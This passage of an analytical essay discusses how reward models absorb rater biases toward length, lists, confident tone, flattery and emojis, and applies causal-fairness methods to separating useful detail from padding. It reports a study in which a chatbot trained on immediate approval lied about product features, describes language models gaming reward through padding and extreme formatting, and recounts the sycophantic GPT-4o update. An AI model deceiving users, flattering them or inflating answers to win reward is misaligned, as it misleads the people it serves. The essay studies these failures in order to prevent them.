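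In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied how far people's approval can diverge from their interests. In their main experiment, a simulated shopper asks a chatbot about three products. Only the chatbot can see a table of the products' features. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a product that lacks a required feature scores −1. Buying a suitable product scores the price of the cheapest suitable one divided by the price paid, so a shopper who pays $500 when the cheapest suitable product costs $400 scores 0.8.

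Liang and colleagues trained a chatbot on feedback that a simulated shopper gave right after the conversation. Satisfaction rose throughout training, while the shopper's actual score fell until it was negative. In one example, the chatbot falsely claimed that two televisions had the 8K resolution the shopper needed. When the researchers trained another version on feedback given after the shopper had learned something about how the purchase turned out, satisfaction and the actual score rose together.

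The experiment gives the fourth view its best support, because anyone who looked only at the approval ratings would have thought the first chatbot was improving. However, the harm came from false claims rather than padding, and the training feedback came from a language model playing the shopper. The chatbot trained with hindsight also did better in a study with human participants.

The researchers could score the shopper's interests because they had written down what the shopper needed. Most requests, such as those for a poem or advice about a quarrel, have no such record. A developer who claims to know users' interests better than users do could also justify almost any correction, and companies should be cautious about claiming that a user's vote was bad for that user.

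Feedback after the event partly answers this worry, since the user still gives the verdict but has better information. But hindsight can be biased too. Biechy and colleagues proved that if people reinterpret bad outcomes to fit what they already believe, there is some chance that they will stay with a worse option forever. Someone impressed by a long answer might similarly go on believing that it had helped. So it is better to have a measure of the outcome that doesn't depend on the user's opinion, where one exists.

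Length that only impresses users does not serve their interests, so it should not count in an answer's favour. It should count against the answer if it wastes users' time or encourages misplaced trust. The randomised comparison of padded and plain answers proposed earlier could show whether padding benefits users, provided that researchers also followed people up later. For example, if the answer explained a medical test and people who read the padded version were more likely to turn up for it, the padding would have served them even though it told them nothing new.

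## Deciding which style influences a reward model should ignore

A longer answer can win votes both because it includes useful detail and because its length impresses raters. A developer who has decided what votes are evidence of still has to deal with this mixture. Researchers who study discrimination by computer programs face a similar problem, because an applicant's gender can affect a hiring decision in several ways, some of which may be fair.

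### Paths from gender to a decision

In the 1970s, the University of California, Berkeley admitted a smaller share of its female applicants than of its male ones. Women had applied more often to competitive departments, and their admission rate was slightly higher than men's after adjustment for department.

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, offer a strict test for such cases. A prediction Ŷ is counterfactually fair if it would have been the same had the person belonged to a different group. With A for the protected attribute, X for the person's other recorded features and U for background factors that nobody recorded, the test is

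P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

The subscript A←a′ means that we imagine changing the attribute to a′ and letting everything it affects change accordingly. Veitch and colleagues note that when the feature is a protected attribute such as race or sex, counterfactual invariance is equivalent to counterfactual fairness. A developer who requires invariance to length is therefore treating length the way counterfactual fairness treats race.

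Under the strict test, any influence of gender on admission to Berkeley would be unfair, including influence through the applicant's choice of department. Kusner and colleagues think influence through that choice is acceptable if the choice was under the applicant's control. Their supplement gives a weaker test that rules out only the paths an analyst considers unfair. The two tests are the same if the analyst considers every path unfair.

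Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, call department choice a resolving variable, meaning that gender influences it in a way we accept as non-discriminatory. On their "skeptic viewpoint", a decision shows unresolved discrimination if any causal path leads to it from the protected attribute without passing through a resolving variable. The opposite "benevolent viewpoint" allows every path except those through a variable identified as a proxy, such as a first name that reveals someone's race.

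The data do not show whether department choice is a resolving variable. Someone who believes that schools steered girls away from the less competitive subjects could accept the same causal graph and still call the result unfair.

Nabi and Shpitser (2017), in *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, measure discrimination by the size of the effect along the disallowed paths, which they call a path-specific effect. Which paths to disallow depends on the setting. If men and women score differently on a fitness test, an employer may fairly use the test to hire construction workers but not accountants.

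Useful detail could play the same role for length that department choice plays for gender. The comparison has limits, though. Discrimination wrongs a person, but scoring a long answer too low does not wrong the answer, so the reason for barring a path has to be its effect on readers. Kusner and colleagues also take the list of protected attributes as given, and no law includes length in such a list. However, style is much easier to experiment on, because a researcher can pad an answer but cannot change an applicant's gender without changing the rest of their life.

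### Splitting a 12-point advantage

Suppose that longer answers beat shorter ones 62% of the time, 12 points above an even split. Useful detail accounts for 7 of those points and impression alone for 5. An experimenter could find this out by writing several versions of each answer and having raters compare them with the short original:

| Win rate against the short original | No added detail | Useful detail added |
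| --- | --- | --- |
| Original length | 50% | 57% |
| Longer | 55% | 62% |

The longer version with no added detail is padded. The version with added detail at the original length is worded more tightly to fit the detail in.

Nabi and Shpitser use the notation Y(a, M(a′)) for the outcome when one variable takes the value a but a second variable, M, stays as it would have been under a′. Here M is the amount of useful detail. The direct effect of length is

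Y(long, M(short)) − Y(short, M(short)) = 55 − 50 = 5

and the indirect effect through detail is

Y(long, M(long)) − Y(long, M(short)) = 62 − 55 = 7

The two add up to the total effect of 12, because the padded version's 55 cancels out. Fairness researchers often have to imagine the mixed case Y(long, M(short)), but here it is the padded answer.

A developer could build three different reward models for these raters. They would predict the following votes:

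| Pair | Model that keeps all 12 points | Model that keeps none | Model that keeps the 7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Longer answer with detail beats the short original | 62% | 50% | 57% |
| Padded answer beats the short original | 55% | 50% | 50% |
| Longer answer with detail beats the padded answer | 57% | 50% | 57% |

The reward model that keeps all 12 points predicts the raters' choices best. It also scores padded answers higher by ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20, so a language model can raise its score by adding words that add no information.

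If a reward model's scores don't depend at all on how long the writer decided to make an answer, they also can't reflect the useful detail that came from that decision. Training a language model on those scores wouldn't teach it to include explanations that readers need.

The model that keeps the 7 points predicts votes less well than the first model because it is designed to leave out the 5 points from impression. It gives useful detail a lead of about 0.28 and padding no lead, so it is invariant to padding. Whether a reward model should be "invariant to length" therefore depends on which longer version the developer compares with the short one.

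Nabi and Shpitser found a similar compromise when they predicted which defendants in Florida would reoffend. For illustration, they treated the influence of race through prior convictions as fair and its direct influence as unfair. An unrestricted model was right 67.8% of the time. Accuracy fell to 66.4% when they limited only the direct influence and to 64.0% when they dropped race from the model. But how fair the restricted model is depends on which influences are classed as fair. Anyone who thinks that the police and courts convict people unevenly by race would say that it still discriminates.

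### What the third model requires

To build the model that keeps the 7 points, the developer needs both the 62% and the experiment proposed earlier. That experiment combines votes on padded answers, which give the 5 points, with a task that measures usefulness.

The remaining 7 points need a separate check, because detail can impress raters without being useful to them. If the detail doesn't help people with the task, some of the 7 points may belong with the 5.

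The reward model must then learn to tell useful detail from padding in new answers. Pairs that match a detailed answer with a padded one of the same length would help, because length can't influence those votes. The developer could also pair each original answer with a padded version and label the two a tie.

Hiding length from the reward model would not achieve the same result, even if it were possible to hide length from a program that reads the whole answer. Kusner and colleagues imagine an insurer that charges more for red cars because aggressive drivers prefer them. If people of one race also prefer red cars, but drive no worse than anyone else, the insurer overcharges them. In a simple linear version of the example, a formula can subtract race's contribution and recover what colour reveals about aggression, but only if it uses race as well as colour. Similarly, the number of headings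 in an answer may reflect both its length and the writer's care in organising it. To reward only the care, a reward model has to take length into account.

The simple sum also works only if neither length nor detail changes the effect of the other. Suppose the short version with added detail is so cramped that it wins only 53% of the time instead of 57%, while the other win rates stay the same. Detail now adds 3 points to a short answer and 7 to a long one. Length adds 5 points to an answer without the detail and 9 to an answer with it. We can divide the total of 12 points between length and detail as 5 + 7 or as 9 + 3, because 4 of the points arise only when the two occur together.

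Nabi and Shpitser's formulas assign those 4 points to detail only because they change length first. The reward model should keep the points if the extra room made the detail easier to follow, since they then reflect usefulness, but not if the length just made raters overrate the detail. The votes are the same in both cases, so the developer again needs to know how well readers did with each version.

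Averages over many prompts can mislead in a similar way. If detail adds 14 points when people ask for an explanation and nothing when they ask for a date, and the two kinds of request are equally common, the average is 7. A reward model that added 7 points to every longer answer would give too little credit for detail in explanations and too much when people ask for a date.

Sometimes a developer can't separate the paths. Nabi and Shpitser suggest limiting a larger effect that includes the unfair path, but warn that this works only if the effects along the paths have the same sign. Suppose length gains an answer 5 points by impressing raters and loses it 5 by making the main point harder to find. The total effect is zero, so limiting only the total would not remove the points gained by impressing raters. For predictions about reoffending, Nabi and Shpitser would rather have "failure today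 and a better method tomorrow" than an improper correction. A rough correction is easier to defend when the stakes are lower, as when the worst outcome is a recipe that is slightly too brief.

### Five features

For most features of style, no experiment has separated the paths, so the choice between the skeptic and benevolent viewpoints matters. A skeptic would have the reward model ignore a feature until there is evidence that it helps readers, while someone with the benevolent viewpoint would have the model reward it until there is evidence that it misleads them. It seems reasonable to be skeptical where a mistake could cause harm, as with confident tone, and less strict about emojis.

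**Worked steps** let a reader check a calculation or learn the method, but they can also make a wrong answer look careful. A reward model should give credit for steps only if they are correct and lead to the stated answer. How much credit they deserve depends on the reader. A student revising for an exam needs the steps, while a cook converting cups to grams probably just wants the number.

**Lists** appeared in 38.8% of winning answers and 31.7% of losing ones in the Chatbot Arena votes that Zhang and colleagues analysed. A list helps when the items are separate and the reader will want to find one of them, as with things to pack for a trip. It is a poor way to present an argument in which each point depends on the one before, because writers tend to drop the words that connect the points. The best format also depends on the reader. An expert looking for one setting in a program may want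 a list of settings, while a beginner may need a paragraph on how they work together. A reward model that either ignored lists or always rewarded them would miss these differences.

**Confident tone** should count only through accuracy. The experiments by Steyvers and Hosking and their colleagues suggest that a firm tone informs readers when it matches the chance that an answer is right, and can hide errors when it doesn't. A reward model should therefore assess the match. One standard way is to subtract the squared gap between the stated confidence and the outcome, counting a correct answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Suppose a language model has a 60% chance of being right. If it claims to be 90% sure, its average penalty is

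0.6 × 0.1² + 0.4 × 0.9² = 0.33

If it claims to be 60% sure, the penalty is

0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24

so it does better by being honest about its uncertainty. The method needs questions with known answers, and ordinary wording has to be translated into a probability. It also shouldn't apply to every prompt. Someone who asks for a rousing campaign speech wants it to sound confident.

**Flattery** is praise given regardless of quality, unlike informative praise such as a teacher's comment on which paragraph of an essay works best. The reader learns nothing from flattery, and may submit a weak job application because they believed it. A reward model should give it no credit when someone wants an assessment, even if the person enjoys it. Flattery is acceptable when the user asks for an affectionate birthday toast, where exaggeration is expected. Encouragement may also help a discouraged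 beginner, but a chatbot can offer it without overstating how good their work is.

**Emojis** rarely make an answer more accurate or more misleading, so they are mostly a matter of taste, and relying on votes is more justified for them than for other style features. But a majority vote is a poor guide to what individual users want when tastes differ. Emojis suit a message to a friend better than a letter to a landlord, and they can be a nuisance to blind users whose software reads each one aloud by name. The reward model should score emojis according to the request and the user's known wishes instead of applying one preference to everyone.

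### A style people like can still go too far

Some style influences do no harm, and raters would stand by them after reflection. Zhang and colleagues argue that even a genuine human preference for a format can cause problems in training. Adding formatting is easier for a language model than improving its content, and many training methods keep using the reward model to score the language model's new answers. The style can therefore become more extreme as training continues.

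The researchers took a version of Llama 3 that already used bold text and lists often and trained it with reward models that had a planted preference for bold text or lists. It then used them even more. Because the researchers had planted the preferences, the experiment shows that a reward model's preference for a style can make a language model use it more, but not how large the effect of a real human preference would be.

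A made-up case shows why the range of the training data matters. Suppose raters compared answers with between 0 and 10 bold phrases and slightly preferred having more of them, so a reward model learned to add 0.05 points per phrase. An answer with 10 bold phrases then scores 0.5 points higher than a plain one and wins about 62% of the time. If the language model learns to write 60 bold phrases, its lead grows to 3 points, and the reward model predicts it will win 95% of the time. None of the raters saw such an answer, and most would probably find it unreadable.

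This is a good reason not to extrapolate, but it doesn't follow that the reward model should ignore bold text. A developer could instead cap the reward. With b for the number of bold phrases, the bonus would be

0.05 × min(b, 10)

The reward model would still reflect the raters' taste within the range they saw, but would add no reward for the eleventh phrase. Invariance would also remove the reward within that range. Nabi and Shpitser's method allows a similar compromise, since an analyst can keep the effect along a path within lower and upper limits instead of removing it.

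Even with a cap, the language model could earn the full bonus by putting 10 bold phrases in every answer, including replies that need only two sentences. To prevent this, the developer would have to make the cap depend on the request, or collect new votes on the trained model's answers and adjust the scores. A cap also works better for matters of taste than for flattery or misplaced confidence, because even a small amount of either can mislead.

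### The withdrawal of a flattering model

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company released an update to its GPT-4o model on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it on 28 April. Users had appeared to like the update in tests, but it had made the model noticeably more sycophantic. Besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

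The update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that people give ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believed that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Before the launch, some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but a small user trial went well. OpenAI launched the update on the basis of the trial, and later called this the wrong decision. It wrote that user feedback was essential, but that interpreting it correctly was ultimately the company's responsibility.

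That amounts to treating approval as a measurement that the developer may correct. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. Under that approach, developers would still rely on users' judgments, but would collect them later.

The case is a strong example of why a developer might overrule users' approval, but it is less clearly about style, because urging someone to act on impulse is a matter of content as much as tone. Neither statement gives figures from the user trial or reports whether the people who had liked the update changed their minds. OpenAI also considered user feedback after the launch, so it was not simply putting its own judgment above everyone else's.

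### Published rules on style

OpenAI already had a rule against this behaviour in its *Model Spec*, a public description of how it wants its models to behave. An early version, as outlined in the commentator Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, included "Don't be sycophantic" and a rule against formatting errors, both of which users could override. But the written rule was of little use without a way to measure sycophancy, and before the GPT-4o launch the company had no specific test for it in its release process.

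On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the document around five broad values, including honesty, avoiding harm and staying faithful to what people intend. The revision also retired most of the detailed guidance on style, according to company announcements collected in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026). On the same day, OpenAI changed GPT-6 for users of its Free and Go plans to make its answers more concise and less flattering, but left the main GPT-6 model on the more expensive Plus and Pro plans unchanged. In May, an update to another model had reduced overly long and bullet-heavy answers, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026).

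OpenAI therefore still makes decisions about length, lists and flattery, but it now explains them less through detailed published rules. In its notes on these updates, it tells users that answers have become shorter, but not how it decides when a longer one would be better.

The revised document does address the conflict between approval and a user's considered wishes. OpenAI criticises a model that "optimizes for immediate approval", but also one that privately decides what a person "really" wants, in a passage quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026). OpenAI says the model should consider how the user might respond to relevant information or more time to think, and help them reflect, without treating its own prediction as their decision. This guidance is about conversations, but the same caution applies to reward models, because a developer who removes a style on the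 grounds that users would reject it on reflection is also relying on a prediction.

Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, has a corresponding document called a constitution. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's emphasis on principles and rules of action, and thinks the October revision widened the contrast. Both approaches can treat flattery as bad, but they have different strengths when applied to style. Outsiders can check an answer against a rule such as "don't flatter the user", even if they argue about borderline cases. It is harder to check whether a model chose the length a considerate writer would have. But a standard based on character can adapt more easily to the prompt and the reader, which matters for lists and worked steps.

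What counts as style is disputed. Mowshowitz objects that the guidance OpenAI retired as style included instructions to love humanity and be curious, which he considers more than stylistic.

### Developers, raters or users?

Users have the best claim to decide matters of taste, since they have to read the answers. OpenAI lets ChatGPT users choose a general style and tone and adjust its warmth and use of emojis. After the GPT-4o episode, it acknowledged that a single default could not suit all 500 million people then using ChatGPT each week. Settings work well for features that users can judge for themselves. They don't solve the problem of misplaced confidence, because users who are misled by a confident answer can't tell that it is wrong. Somebody also has to choose the default for people who never open the settings menu.

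Raters could help choose that default if developers ask suitable questions. Zhang and colleagues compared two datasets in which GPT-4 was the judge. In the dataset where GPT-4 gave an overall preference, bold text was more than twice as common in winning answers as in losing ones. In the other, where it scored qualities such as helpfulness and honesty separately, bold text appeared in 3.2% of winning answers and 2.6% of losing ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest that scoring qualities separately may have reduced the influence of format. The evidence is weak, because the answers in the two datasets came from different models and lists were still more common among winners in both. Developers could test the idea by asking some human raters for an overall preference and others to judge each quality separately, using the same pairs of answers.

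Developers have to make some of these decisions, because they write the questions for raters and choose how to train the reward model. But they could have commercial reasons to keep a style that harms users or to remove one that helps them. For example, flattery may keep customers coming back, and shorter answers cost less to produce.

Before collecting votes, developers should therefore state which influences they intend to remove, and they should publish their evidence afterwards. OpenAI revised its Model Spec in September 2025 partly in response to public input. A company could publish a rule for length that gives credit for useful detail but not for padding, and explain how it tells the two apart. Users who disagreed would then have something specific to challenge.
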